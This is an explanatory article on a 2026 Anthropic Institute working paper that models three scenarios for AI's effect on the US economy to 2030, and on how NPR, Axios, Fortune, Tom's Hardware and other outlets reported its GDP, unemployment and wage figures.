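# How the press reported Anthropic's 2026 economic scenarios for AI

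## The paper, its model and its three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) is a paper by the economists Anton Korinek, Charles I. Jones, Szymon Sacher, Tess Cotter and Peter McCrory. It sets out three possible paths for the US economy from 2026 to 2030, which differ in how capable artificial intelligence becomes, how widely people use it and how much human work it replaces. The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic, released it as Working Paper 2026-02 on 9 September 2026. Press coverage began the same day, including *How AI might reshape the economy* by Brown (2026) for the news site Axios. Over the following weeks, much of the attention went to two numbers from the most dramatic path, an economy worth $44.4 trillion and unemployment of nearly one in five among professional and office workers.

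The paper has a public companion web page, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which explains the model in plain language. The page also has a "scenario explorer", where visitors can enter their own expectations about AI and see the 2030 economy that would follow from them. It is a much easier introduction to the subject than the paper, whose model has 44 equations for every simulated month.

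The Institute is part of Anthropic, which set it up in March 2026 under co-founder Jack Clark and merged three research teams into it, including the one that studies the economy. The Decoder, an AI news site, described it as an internal think tank of around 30 people. Korinek joined when it was founded, on leave from a professorship at the University of Virginia. Jones is a Stanford economist who co-leads a Federal Reserve advisory group on productivity and jobs, according to SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*. In the Institute's research agenda, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the Institute's work would shape the company's decisions.

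The paper comes from a company that sells AI, and several of its inputs come from records of how people use the company's model, Claude. The five economists say the views are their own and not necessarily Anthropic's. Outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, both prominent scholars of automation, commented on a draft. Two features of the final economic model, a rising return to capital and wages that diverge between occupations, respond to reviewers' comments. Anthropic notes that it did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

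A "scenario", as the title uses the word, describes what would follow if certain assumptions held. A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how probable it is. For a $300,000 loan over thirty years, for example, a mortgage calculator gives a monthly payment of about $1,610 at 5 percent interest and about $2,410 at 9 percent, without predicting interest rates. Someone who adds that rates will hit 9 percent has made a forecast. The scenario explorer works like this calculator, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to its outputs.

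### How the model works

Anthropic starts from the idea that a job is a bundle of tasks, and uses a nurse as its example. She draws blood, checks on patients, charts their vital signs and orders supplies for the ward. AI cannot bathe a patient. It can help her draft discharge instructions, so that she still does the task but faster, which economists call augmentation. It might take over the charting and ordering, which is automation. It might also create new work for her, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients by urgency.

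AI does not take hold of a task all at once, either. Some lawyers review contracts with AI while others go on without it, so the model counts single performances of a task. Each performance with AI costs less than it did before, and the savings add up to higher output. For the "substantial" scenario, Korinek and colleagues give the arithmetic. AI can affect 30 percent of the economy's tasks, and people use it for 40 percent of the performances of those tasks, which makes 12 percent of all the work. Multiply by a productivity gain of 0.45 (in logarithms, explained below) and by 0.6, the weight of labor in the economy:

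0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.6 ≈ 0.032

That is a rise in productivity of about 3 percent. GDP rises more, by 8.3 percent, mainly because automated work runs on capital (machines, software and computing power). Higher demand for capital raises the return on it, so investors supply nearly 14 percent more than they would have without AI.

When AI takes over a piece of work outright, the entire wage for that work goes to the owners of capital, even if the AI is only slightly cheaper than the worker was. The labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, is about 60 percent today and falls as automation spreads.

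The model divides the US workforce into two groups. About 62 percent of workers are in management, professional, sales and office jobs, which the paper calls "cognitive occupations". The web tool calls the people in them "knowledge workers". In the model, AI directly affects only these workers' tasks, and it affects everyone else, from electricians to cooks, indirectly. The division is rough. Registered nurses fall on the knowledge-work side because they belong to the official category of healthcare practitioners, yet both the paper and the web tool mention nursing as a job that a displaced software engineer might move into.

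As AI spreads, firms need fewer knowledge workers. Demand for work that AI does not touch rises as the economy grows richer. If architects and permit offices get faster, for example, more building projects go ahead and builders hire. The labor force is the same size with or without AI, so people have to move from knowledge work to the other group of jobs, and the model's unemployment comes from the difficulty of moving. Pay in knowledge work does not fall fast enough for employers to keep everyone, so they lay people off. Those people look for jobs in fields where their experience counts for little. In normal times about one in seven people who find a job changes group, and Korinek and colleagues infer from this that searching outside one's own group is only 17 percent as effective as searching within it. They keep that value in the modest scenario and cut it to 8 percent in the substantial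 scenario and 4 percent in the extreme one.

One setting instead helps displaced workers in the extreme scenario, where employers in the growing occupations each month advertise half of the jobs they need to fill, compared with a tenth in the modest scenario. But everyone in the model who changes group must first become unemployed. Real labor markets adjust in large part through people entering and leaving the workforce, as when an office manager retires and a young person trains as a plumber, so this simplification probably raises the unemployment figures somewhat.

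AI also speeds up research, but this adds little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been, because new ideas accumulate slowly and much research still depends on physical work. The economists include the effects of AI building better AI in the productivity gain they assume from the outset, rather than modeling the process itself.

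### What changes from one scenario to the next

Five assumptions about AI do most of the work in separating the scenarios. These are their values at the start of 2030:

| Assumption | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of those on which people use it | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Productivity gain where they use it (log) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
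| Share of AI's work that is automation | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first row covers all tasks, including manual ones. Knowledge work makes up only 62 percent of the total, so a value of 0.5 means that AI can do about four-fifths of knowledge work. The gains in the third row are natural logarithms, so 0.30 means that work with AI is about 35 percent more productive, 0.45 means 57 percent, and 0.80 means that productivity more than doubles.

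For the first two rows there are measurements of where things stand now. Korinek and colleagues put the share of tasks that AI affected in mid-2026 at 0.14, based on the work for which people use Claude. They put the share of use at 0.10, starting from Census Bureau surveys in which 18 percent of firms reported using AI in late 2025, and then marking the figure down because firms that adopt AI use it for few tasks. Multiply the two and AI was doing about 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. By 2030 the figure is 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 in the substantial and 30 in the extreme. The extreme scenario therefore needs a roughly twentyfold increase in three and a half years, and a reader who finds that hard to believe has found the main reason to doubt its results. (A reader who finds it easy to believe should take them correspondingly seriously.)

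Current use of Claude gives the automation shares some support. About half of the conversations in its chat product look like automation, meaning that the user hands over a task and the model carries it out. On the interface that software developers use, the share is about three-quarters. The guide for new tasks is history. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated that new tasks for American workers roughly kept pace with automation between 1947 and 1987, and ran at about half its pace over the next thirty years. The modest scenario assumes that the later rate continues. The extreme scenario sets the rate at zero, which matches neither period, and assumes that AI, unlike earlier technologies, gives people no new knowledge work to do.

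The scenario explorer lets users change these settings independently, so someone can model very capable AI that mostly assists people, or fast adoption of AI that saves little time. Across the three named scenarios, capability, use, automation and job-search difficulty all rise together, so the scenarios differ more than they would if only the technology changed.

Korinek and colleagues also compare each scenario with other estimates. The modest scenario gives an effect slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, which is among the lowest in the field. The substantial one resembles what banks and consultancies were forecasting in 2023. For the extreme one, they refer to the literature on artificial general intelligence, including *AI 2027*, a narrative account of very rapid progress. Anthropic reports that some reviewers felt the extreme case was better read as a thought experiment, while others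 thought the modest case understated what was already visible in the data.

### The results for 2030

The table shows Korinek and colleagues' main results for the start of 2030. The "no-AI path" is their comparison economy, which grows 2 percent a year without AI.

| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6 | 8.3 | 32.4 |
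| GDP growth, percent per year | 2.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 15.4 |
| Unemployment rate, knowledge workers, percent | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment rate, all workers, percent | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Knowledge-work employment, percent change since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Wages of knowledge workers, percent against the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −11.5 |
| Wages of all other workers, percent against the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1 | +5.9 | +33.6 |
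| Labor share, percent of income | 60.0 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 45.2 |

The modest scenario is close to normal conditions. Over four years, it adds extra GDP equal to ten months of normal growth. In the substantial scenario, growth reaches 5.4 percent, faster than in any year of the 1990s internet boom, while unemployment stays at a level the US has often had. The extreme scenario has no precedent in US history.

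The rows do not all use the same point of comparison. The growth rates cover only the final twelve months, so the extreme scenario's 15.4 percent is the economy's growth rate by January 2030, not its average over the whole period. Employment is relative to mid-2026. GDP and wages are relative to the no-AI path, which is itself rising, and this matters most for knowledge workers' pay. In the extreme scenario they earn 11.5 percent less than they would have without AI. Since their pay would otherwise have grown, the drop from the mid-2026 level is smaller, roughly 6 percent at the model's normal rate of wage growth. Anthropic's own web page omits this distinction in its text on wages, where knowledge workers' pay in the extreme scenario falls "by more than 10% by 2030".

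Some of these numbers also depend heavily on assumptions that are the same in all three scenarios. One is how fast knowledge workers' pay adjusts. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap to the market-clearing wage closes each year, and they acknowledge that economists have no agreed value for this rate. If pay adjusted instantly, unemployment among knowledge workers in the extreme scenario would be 2.6 percent instead of 17.9 percent, but their wages would be 42 percent below the no-AI path. If it adjusted very slowly, their unemployment would reach 24 percent, and those still in work would earn slightly more than without AI. Knowledge workers lose heavily whichever speed is assumed, but the speed affects how much of that loss takes the form of unemployment.

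The supply of capital matters about as much. If investment is much less responsive than the economists assume, the extreme scenario's GDP gain shrinks from 32 to 21 percent, and the average wage across all workers is 9 percent below the no-AI path, rather than almost 10 percent above it as in the main version.

The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. All three start from the same mid-2026 measurements of what AI can affect and how much people use it, and both quantities then follow S-shaped curves that rise slowly at first. With the paper's settings, AI does about 2 percent of the economy's work at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario and about 7 percent in the extreme one. Two years later, the shares are 4 percent and 30 percent. Economic data from 2026 are therefore little help in telling the scenarios apart, and Korinek and colleagues write that none of the three can yet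 be ruled out. They think it may become clearer within a year or two which one the economy is heading toward.

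## The first reports: NPR, Axios and Fortune

The first three reports came out on 9 and 10 September, and none had a result from the model in its headline. NPR published Scott Horsley's 489-word *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact…* online at 9:34 on the morning of the release. Courtenay Brown wrote Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* the same day, mostly in bullet points. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026), the longest of the three, appeared a day later in Fortune's newsletter Eye on AI. NPR and Axios interviewed people at Anthropic. Nolan took Jack Clark's remarks from NPR's story and was the only one of the three to cite economists from outside the company.

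| | NPR | Axios | Nolan, for Fortune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | How AI "could impact the U.S. economy" | How AI "might reshape the economy" | "Three wildly different futures" |
| First figure for a scenario | Nearly 14 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI (extreme) | AI does 4 percent of tasks (modest) | AI can do half of knowledge work (substantial) |
| Order of scenarios | Modest, extreme | Modest, substantial, extreme | Modest, substantial, extreme |
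| Voices | Clark, Korinek | Korinek, McCrory | Clark (from NPR), Ben Moll and Alex Imas (from an essay), Ara Kharazian |
| "No scenario is likeliest" | Fifth of 12 paragraphs | Never outright | Eighth of 15 paragraphs |
| Caveats about the model | None | Politics, catastrophe, recessions, robotics | Missing consumer demand, then Anthropic's own list |

The openings differ more than the headlines. NPR opened by asking whether AI will "light a fire under the U.S. economy", then introduced the interactive tool as a way for people to find their own answers. Axios began with "radically different paths for how AI will transform the economy". Nolan wrote that Anthropic has "three very different visions" of the impact AI "will have", which makes the scenarios sound like things the company expects.

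### What the reports kept of each scenario

NPR described only the modest and extreme scenarios, leaving out the substantial one. In the modest scenario, AI gives the economy "a gentle boost" with little effect on workers, and in the extreme one, GDP and unemployment both soar. NPR also quoted a few sentences about the two ends of the range from what it called a blog post. The same sentences appear in the working paper, separated by a whole section on the substantial scenario.

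NPR's story was short, so describing only the scenarios at the two ends was understandable. But it left out the substantial scenario, and that omission mattered more than usual because the story also mentioned Anthropic's survey of nearly 11,000 American adults about AI. When Korinek and colleagues ran the survey answers through the model, the median results came out close to that scenario.

Axios gave each scenario one bullet point of roughly thirty words, with the share of work that AI does, the GDP gain and the effect on unemployment. The figures match the paper, but Axios explained only in the first bullet that GDP is larger than it would be without AI. The other two bullets have "8.3% larger" and "32% larger" with no comparison, so a reader could easily take 32 percent as growth from today, when growth from mid-2026 would be 40 percent. Axios also put the model's fall in the labor share,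 from 60 to 45 percent, next to the news that the actual share had hit a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter. The model's 60 percent is a conventional value for the US, and the 53 percent evidently comes from a different measure. Axios didn't explain this, so the model's starting point seems out of date.

Nolan stayed close to the wording of Anthropic's web page, but some of the small changes matter. Nolan called AI in the modest scenario "a helpful sidekick", although half of its work there is automation. In the substantial scenario, Nolan wrote, AI can do half of all knowledge work but is "not yet used for all of it". Anthropic adds on its page that most knowledge work still happens without AI, and AI's share in the paper is only about a fifth. For the extreme scenario, Anthropic wrote that AI creates essentially no new knowledge tasks for people. Nolan changed this to "essentially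 no new jobs to replace the ones it takes", which is wrong about the model because employment outside knowledge work grows in every scenario. In the extreme scenario, wages outside knowledge work also end up a third higher than they would be without AI.

Nolan also repeated two growth rates from Anthropic that cover different periods. The economy grows at "twice its normal rate" in the substantial scenario and at 15 percent a year in the extreme one. "Twice" fits the substantial scenario's average from mid-2026 onward, about 4 percent a year compared with a normal 2 percent, but 15 percent is the extreme scenario's rate in the final year. The extreme scenario's average is about 10 percent, and the substantial scenario's final-year rate is 5.4 percent, closer to three times the normal rate than twice. NPR's statement that GDP grows at "more than seven times its current pace" in the extreme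 case also relies on the final year's rate. The average over the whole period is about five times the current pace.

### What Korinek and Clark told the reporters

Korinek, the paper's first author, told NPR that if AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it, it has no economic impact. He told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities increase, how fast it spreads through the economy and how large the productivity gains are.

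Korinek told Axios what to watch but did not predict the outcome. All three things are inputs to the model, and they should distinguish the scenarios sooner than GDP or unemployment will. By the start of 2028, the scenarios differ widely in how much work AI does, but most of the difference in output comes later. Axios was the only one of the three outlets to report when the scenarios diverge, and it usefully warned that unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signals. It also quoted McCrory, another author, who said that people have some "agency over which future is likely to materialize".

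Clark told NPR that he expects the technology to keep developing at "a very, very fast and sustained rate" but to enter the economy more slowly, because getting it into use will be harder than people think. NPR placed him between AI experts, who tend to project a rapid spread, and economists, who tend to be more cautious.

This is a forecast, though a loose one, and the paper contains no forecasts. Clark is not one of its authors, but he leads the institute that published it, and Anthropic credits him with helping to originate the project and providing "direction throughout". A reader could easily mistake his expectation for the paper's finding or for the company's considered view. NPR guarded against the first mistake by reporting, directly before it introduced Clark, that the authors do not predict which outcome is more likely.

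Clark's expectation also fits none of the three scenarios, because capability and use rise together from each one to the next and he expects a lot of the first and less of the second. He gave no numbers, but mixing the paper's settings gives a rough idea of where such a view might lead. Suppose that capability and productivity gains are as high as in the extreme scenario and that people adopt AI as slowly as in the modest one. AI can then affect half of all tasks, and people use it for a fifth of those, so it does 10 percent of the economy's work. The rise in GDP depends mainly on that share multiplied by the productivity gain:

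0.50 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.08

The same product is 0.054 in the substantial scenario and 0.24 in the extreme one. With the substantial scenario's adoption rate, Clark's combination would give 0.16, roughly halfway between the two. Either way, the result falls in the part of the range that NPR left out.

Clark told NPR that if growth reaches the level of the extreme case, policymakers will have options that are "unimaginable today" and "should get ready to spend". He expects slow adoption, however, which would make such growth less likely.

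In Fortune's newsletter, Nolan attributed the "tax windfall" to Clark, although NPR's reporter, not Clark, had brought up the extra tax revenue in NPR's story. The newsletter also repeated Korinek's line about amazing things that nobody uses, nearly word for word, as Nolan's own observation.

### The outside economists in Fortune

Under the heading "Not so fast", Nolan cited a new essay by the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who dismiss predictions of double-digit GDP growth in the next decade. They point out that getting "10 times richer in 15 years" takes growth of 16.6 percent a year, which would make the world 100 times richer in 30 years. The arithmetic is right, but it is an argument against forecasts of explosive growth sustained for decades. The paper's extreme scenario has growth of 15.4 percent in one year, at the end of a model that stops in 2030, and the economists who built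 it do not claim that this will happen. The points Nolan reports from the essay are therefore compatible with the paper.

Moll's list of conditions for a growth explosion is more relevant. Automation would have to spread far faster than it ever has, which the extreme scenario simply assumes. AI would have to start improving itself through automated research. Anthropic also says on its own page that the extreme scenario "would likely require recursively self-improving AI", but Fortune's readers heard of this condition only from a skeptic. People would also have to keep spending on whatever AI makes cheap. Korinek and colleagues are already fairly cautious about this. They treat tasks as complements, so when AI makes some tasks cheaper, the share of spending on them falls. Moll's other conditions, enough demand to absorb the new output and no major cyber incident that derails trust and investment,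 concern things the model leaves out.

Moll also suspects that AI insiders extrapolate from their own part of the tech industry to the whole economy, as he says industry insiders did in Germany's 2022 gas crisis. That is a reasonable worry about a paper from an AI company, although two of its five authors, Korinek and Jones, are economists who made their careers in academia.

Nolan did not mention that Moll was among the economists who commented on a draft of the paper, or that he has bet on the question. According to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll staked $40,000 in August that US GDP per person will not grow by 15 percent or more in a single year by the end of 2033. His side gave odds of 4 to 1, which makes sense only if he thinks the chance of such growth is below 20 percent. In the extreme scenario, growth in the last year would be high enough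 for him to lose the bet, four years before the deadline.

Nolan concluded that the data seem to point to "a slower, stranger version of the internet age". Part of the evidence came from Ramp, which tracks business spending on AI through companies' cards and invoices. Ramp found that AI adoption rose only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1 percent. Its economist Ara Kharazian told Nolan that, apart from coding agents, the AI labs have not yet built a product that meaningfully raises productivity for most white-collar workers.

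Kharazian's judgment bears on the productivity gain, one of the model's main inputs. The adoption figure is less helpful because it is the share of businesses that pay for AI, while the model measures the share of work that uses AI. The 56.1 percent therefore can't be compared directly with the 60 percent that the extreme scenario assumes for 2030 (the comparable figure for mid-2026 is 10 percent). Since all three scenarios start from the same conditions in mid-2026, a slow August fits any of them. Nolan may be right, but it was too early to tell from data like these.

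### What the side-by-side format did

Presenting the scenarios in parallel made the coverage much more accurate because it kept the large numbers attached to their conditions. In Axios, the scenario with unemployment of nearly 12 percent comes right after one with 4.6 percent and another with hardly any change. Axios explains in the same bullet point that the high figure goes with AI doing nearly a third of the economy's work. This probably protected readers better than a disclaimer would have. Axios never reported outright that the economists don't call any scenario the most likely, but its article is still hard to misread as a prediction of 12 percent unemployment.

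But readers who see three scenarios side by side may also treat them as equally plausible, or take the middle one as the sensible guess, and Korinek and colleagues give no support for either. The scenarios are also unevenly spaced. The GDP gain in the extreme scenario is about four times the gain in the substantial one and twenty times the gain in the modest one. The three scenarios also leave out mixed cases, such as very capable AI that spreads slowly, which is what Clark expects.

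The most useful fact missing from all three reports is that AI was doing 1.4 percent of the economy's work in mid-2026. Axios gave the shares for 2030, but without the 2026 figure a reader cannot see that even the modest scenario needs AI's share to nearly triple. All three reports also left out that the economists made it harder for displaced workers to change occupation in the more dramatic scenarios. Some of the extreme scenario's unemployment therefore comes from an assumption about the job market rather than from AI's abilities.

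The reports also left out the reviewers' objections, several of which Anthropic lists on its web page. Some of the economists who read the draft questioned whether occupations exposed to AI will shrink at all, and more than one thought the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. NPR and Axios quoted nobody from outside the company, but they could have taken some independent criticism from that page.

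## The growth headline: $44.4 trillion, and who would receive it

Five days after the release, the computer hardware news site Tom's Hardware put the model's largest number in a headline. The article by Ferreira (2026), *Anthropic says AI can boost U.S. GDP by 32%*, gave the result as "up to $44.4 trillion in four years". According to the second half of the headline, the model predicted that people who lose their work to AI "may have to switch to jobs like electrician and nurse".

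Tom's Hardware marked the article as premium content for paying members, so many readers probably saw only the headline and two summary lines. In one, Ferreira tied the growth to "the most extreme scenarios", a condition missing from the headline. (The paper has three scenarios, only one of them extreme, and GDP rises in all three.) The other was a joke that the tech job market "might argue that future has already arrived". Korinek and colleagues are more cautious, describing AI's effects on the labor market so far as relatively muted and the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed.

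### Where $44.4 trillion comes from

In the paper's results, GDP appears as percentages and as an index. The dollar figures are on Anthropic's web page, and they are easy to rebuild. In the chart that Axios published, an economy without AI grows from about $31 trillion in January 2026 to $33.56 trillion in January 2030. GDP in the extreme scenario is 32.4 percent above that:

$33.56 trillion × 1.324 ≈ $44.4 trillion

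Anthropic calculates these amounts in 2025 prices, which exclude later inflation. If prices rise 2 percent a year, GDP in current dollars in early 2030 would be nearer $49 trillion in the extreme scenario and about $37 trillion with no AI. This matters for anyone checking the $44.4 trillion figure against official statistics in 2030, because inflation and ordinary growth alone would account for much of the increase from today's GDP to that figure.

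The extreme scenario also produces three different percentages for growth. All of them are correct, but they answer different questions:

| Percentage | What it compares with January 2030 | Difference in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 32.4 | The same month without AI ($33.6 trillion) | $10.9 trillion |
| About 40 | Mid-2026 (about $31.7 trillion) | About $12.7 trillion |
| 15.4 | January 2029 (about $38.1 trillion) | About $6.3 trillion |

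Only the first is AI's contribution. The final twelve months alone account for half of the whole rise since mid-2026. Korinek and colleagues also measure annual growth in logarithms, and 15.4 on that scale is 16.6 percent in the ordinary sense. (This is almost exactly the rate in the essay by Moll and Imas that Nolan cited.)

Ferreira's headline attaches a time span to the first percentage, stating that AI can boost GDP by 32 percent in four years. That is right if "boost" means AI's own contribution, but most readers will think it means the economy grows by 32 percent in total. That growth would take GDP from $31 trillion to about $41 trillion, $3.4 trillion short of the figure in the same headline.

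The wording was plainly wrong by the next day, when Jha (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Says AI Could Boost US GDP by 32% in Four Years*, on the site TechStory, that AI "could increase US gross domestic product by 32% over four years". Ferreira's article was probably the source, since Jha's has the same two numbers and an image from Tom's Hardware. Jha's opening paragraphs call the result a "projection" and a "forecast", and mention neither the extreme scenario nor an economy without AI.

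Other headlines used the growth rate. On 11 September, Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026) used the final year's rate from the same scenario. A growth rate avoids the problem of the missing comparison, since readers know it compares the economy with itself a year earlier. But people who saw 15 percent in one headline and 32 percent in the other could not tell that both numbers described the same economy.

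### What "can" and "up to" preserve

The modest and substantial scenarios end at $34.1 trillion and $36.3 trillion. AI adds about half a trillion dollars to annual output in the modest scenario, $2.8 trillion in the substantial one and $10.9 trillion in the extreme one. Ferreira's headline includes only the extreme scenario.

"Can" makes clear that the outcome is possible rather than expected, and "up to" suggests that there are lower results, but readers can't tell from either that the smallest gain is a twentieth of the largest. "Can" also makes the number sound like a property of the technology, as in "aspirin can reduce fever". In the model, the gain depends just as much on how widely people use AI as on what it can do.

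In Anthropic's survey of American adults, the median GDP implied by people's answers was about $36.4 trillion, compared with the headline figure of $44.4 trillion. The median was 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, though Anthropic's web page rounds this increase up to 10 percent. Only around one respondent in ten had views in line with the extreme scenario.

A headline has room to say which scenario a figure comes from. When the $44.4 trillion figure returned in October, EconoTimes did so in four words with the headline *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario*.

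### How much the figure depends on new capital

The extreme scenario can produce more than $44.4 trillion, although "up to" also suggests a ceiling. With the same assumptions about AI, GDP in 2030 could be anywhere from $40.7 trillion to $48.1 trillion, depending on how easily the economy can add capital.

Investors supply more capital when it earns more. In their model, Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock ends up about 3 percent larger for every 1 percent rise in the rental rate, the price of using capital for a year. They took half of the long-run value from a 2022 paper by Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo, because that paper's economy takes decades to adjust. They acknowledge that 3 percent is still higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They chose it because AI mostly needs computing power, which companies can finance on world markets and build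 in a year or two.

They then reran the extreme scenario with other values. The dollar amounts below apply their percentages to the $33.56 trillion economy without AI.

| Extreme scenario, January 2030 | Response of 1 | Response of 3 (main version) | Response of 6 | Unlimited supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, percent above the no-AI path | 21.3 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| GDP, trillions of dollars | 40.7 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
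| Capital stock, percent above the no-AI path | 33.5 | 56.3 | 67.1 | 82.2 |
| Average wage, percent against the no-AI path | −9.2 | +9.7 | +18.3 | +30.1 |
| Labor share, percent of income | 41.2 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 49.1 |

None of the $7.4 trillion range comes from different views about AI, yet the range is nearly three times what AI adds to the economy in the substantial scenario.

The capital row is a good reason to be skeptical of the higher figures. In the model, the capital stock is about 3.5 times annual GDP, so an economy without AI would have roughly $117 trillion of capital in January 2030. Another 56 percent is about $66 trillion, or around two years of US output. This would come on top of normal investment, and nearly all of it would have to be in place within three and a half years. Some of the money could come from abroad, but even the version with a response of 1, which is supposed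 to represent scarce capital, needs an extra $39 trillion. The model does not include people's decisions about how much to save, so it doesn't test whether they could pay for this investment. This is probably the least plausible part of the extreme scenario after the twentyfold increase in AI's share of work.

### Whether workers "get left behind"

Other outlets reported the same results as bad news. The Tom's Guide headline *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* continues "the economy gets 32% richer while workers get left behind". The Indian weekly Open Magazine framed the results similarly on 10 September in *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns*.

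Multiplying GDP by the labor share gives the amounts that would go to workers and to owners of capital (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding):

| January 2030, trillions of 2025 dollars | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To workers | 20.1 | 20.3 | 20.4 | 20.1 |
| To owners of capital | 13.4 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 24.4 |
| GDP | 33.6 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 44.4 |

Tom's Guide has a point about workers as a group. Korinek and colleagues put total labor income in the extreme scenario 0.5 percent above the no-AI path, a difference too small to show in the table. Nearly all of the $10.9 trillion goes to owners of capital. Axios reported this accurately on the first day, writing that workers collectively earn as much as they would if AI did not exist. Workers as a group do slightly better in the substantial scenario, where their total income is 1.4 percent higher,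 even though that economy is $8 trillion smaller.

This may seem to conflict with the paper's average wage, which is 9.7 percent above the no-AI path in the extreme scenario. The average covers only people who have jobs. With unemployment at 11.9 percent, about 88 of every 100 people in the labor force are working, compared with 96 in normal times:

1.097 × (88.1 ÷ 96.2) ≈ 1.005

The higher average wage and the larger number of people without one almost cancel out.

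But the "workers" in the headline include two groups whose pay moves in opposite directions. Knowledge workers' wages are 11.5 percent below the no-AI path and fewer of them have jobs, so their combined pay is 31 percent lower. Other workers' wages are 33.6 percent higher and employment in their occupations is up by about 14 percent, so their combined pay is roughly 50 percent higher. Almost four in ten American workers are in this second group, and they do not appear to be left behind.

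Tom's Guide never mentions the 33.6 percent figure. Its only reference to higher pay outside knowledge work is that demand for construction workers could push up their wages. The rest of the article is better than its headline. It gives the comparison with an economy without AI, says twice that the scenarios are not predictions, and calls the extreme one a "stress test". It also explains that AI could be capable of half of all knowledge work without doing half of it.

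Open Magazine wrongly reports that AI is "performing half of all knowledge work" in the substantial scenario, when the share in the paper is about a fifth. "Squeeze" is otherwise a fair word for what happens to knowledge workers, and the article's first sentence applies it only to them. The article also reports that other workers get larger raises in the substantial scenario, but it omits their raises in the extreme scenario, which are more than five times as large.

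Those raises come from a shortage of workers. In the model, demand for a cook's or a plumber's work grows in step with GDP and falls by half a percent for every 1 percent that their wages rise. When GDP is a third higher, restaurants and builders want many more workers, but displaced office workers are slow to switch occupations, so employers bid up pay. The size of the effect is uncertain. Wages in the other occupations end up 21 percent above the no-AI path if knowledge workers' pay adjusts very slowly, and 70 percent above it if that pay adjusts instantly, because employers then keep most of their knowledge workers and few people move. As Tom's Guide pointed out, the gain also assumes that robots don't advance rapidly in physical work before 2030.

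One commentary, Welborn's (2026) *The Blue-Collar Boom Inside Anthropic's AI Model*, is mainly about these workers. Posted on the conservative site HotAir, it excerpts a Breitbart newsletter in which John Carney and Alex Marlow ask whether AI might bring "a blue-collar renaissance". They concentrate on the substantial scenario, call the extreme one "science fiction-like", and correctly report that the economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios. In the substantial scenario, wages outside knowledge work are 5.9 percent above the no-AI path. That roughly doubles their normal growth over three and a half years, so "boom" is defensible, but "blue-collar" is less so because the group also includes waiters, security guards, hairdressers and home health aides. The model uses a single wage for the whole group, so it can't show whether electricians would gain more than cleaners.

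### What scarce capital does to pay

Both the cheerful and the gloomy headlines depend on the assumption about capital. If insurers, banks and law firms all hand work to AI at about the same time, they will all need computing power. If investors can build data centers quickly, computing power stays cheap, customers get the savings from AI as lower prices, and everyone's pay buys more. If they can't, the price of computing power rises and its owners collect the savings.

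Scarce capital alone turns the extreme scenario's gain in the average wage into a loss, and it turns the substantial scenario's 2.1 percent gain into a 1.6 percent loss. Total pay is even more sensitive to the supply of capital. The labor shares in the capital test imply that workers in the extreme scenario would together receive about $16.8 trillion if capital is scarce and $23.6 trillion if it is unlimited, compared with $20.1 trillion without AI. Workers as a whole could therefore be about 17 percent worse or better off, though the economy would be much larger in both cases.

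But workers' share of income falls in every version. Even with unlimited capital, about three-quarters of the extra output goes to capital. The phrase "left behind" is therefore well supported if it means that workers fall behind the owners of capital, but much less so if it means that they end up poorer.

Some of those owners are also workers, who hold capital through pensions and retirement accounts, and others live abroad. The model does not track who owns what, so it can't be used to identify the recipients more precisely than "capital". Not all of the $10.9 trillion would be available to spend. Korinek and colleagues assume that 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year, so a much larger stock costs more to maintain. By their figures, the extra replacement costs about $3.3 trillion a year, leaving $7.6 trillion of additional income. The true amount could be even smaller, because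 computer chips become obsolete much faster than office buildings and the model treats all capital alike.

This would still be enough to compensate the people who lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping knowledge workers' total income at its no-AI level would take a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, or $4 trillion a year. After that transfer, the rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent ahead. They compare the amount to Social Security and Medicare combined, and note that no society has made transfers on that scale in response to new technology. Neither Tom's Guide nor Open Magazine reported the calculation, although it answers the question their headlines raise. NPR came close by suggesting that fast growth would bring in tax revenue to support displaced workers. But since total pay hardly changes, nearly all of that revenue would have to come from capital income,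 and the US government currently raises most of its money from taxes on pay.

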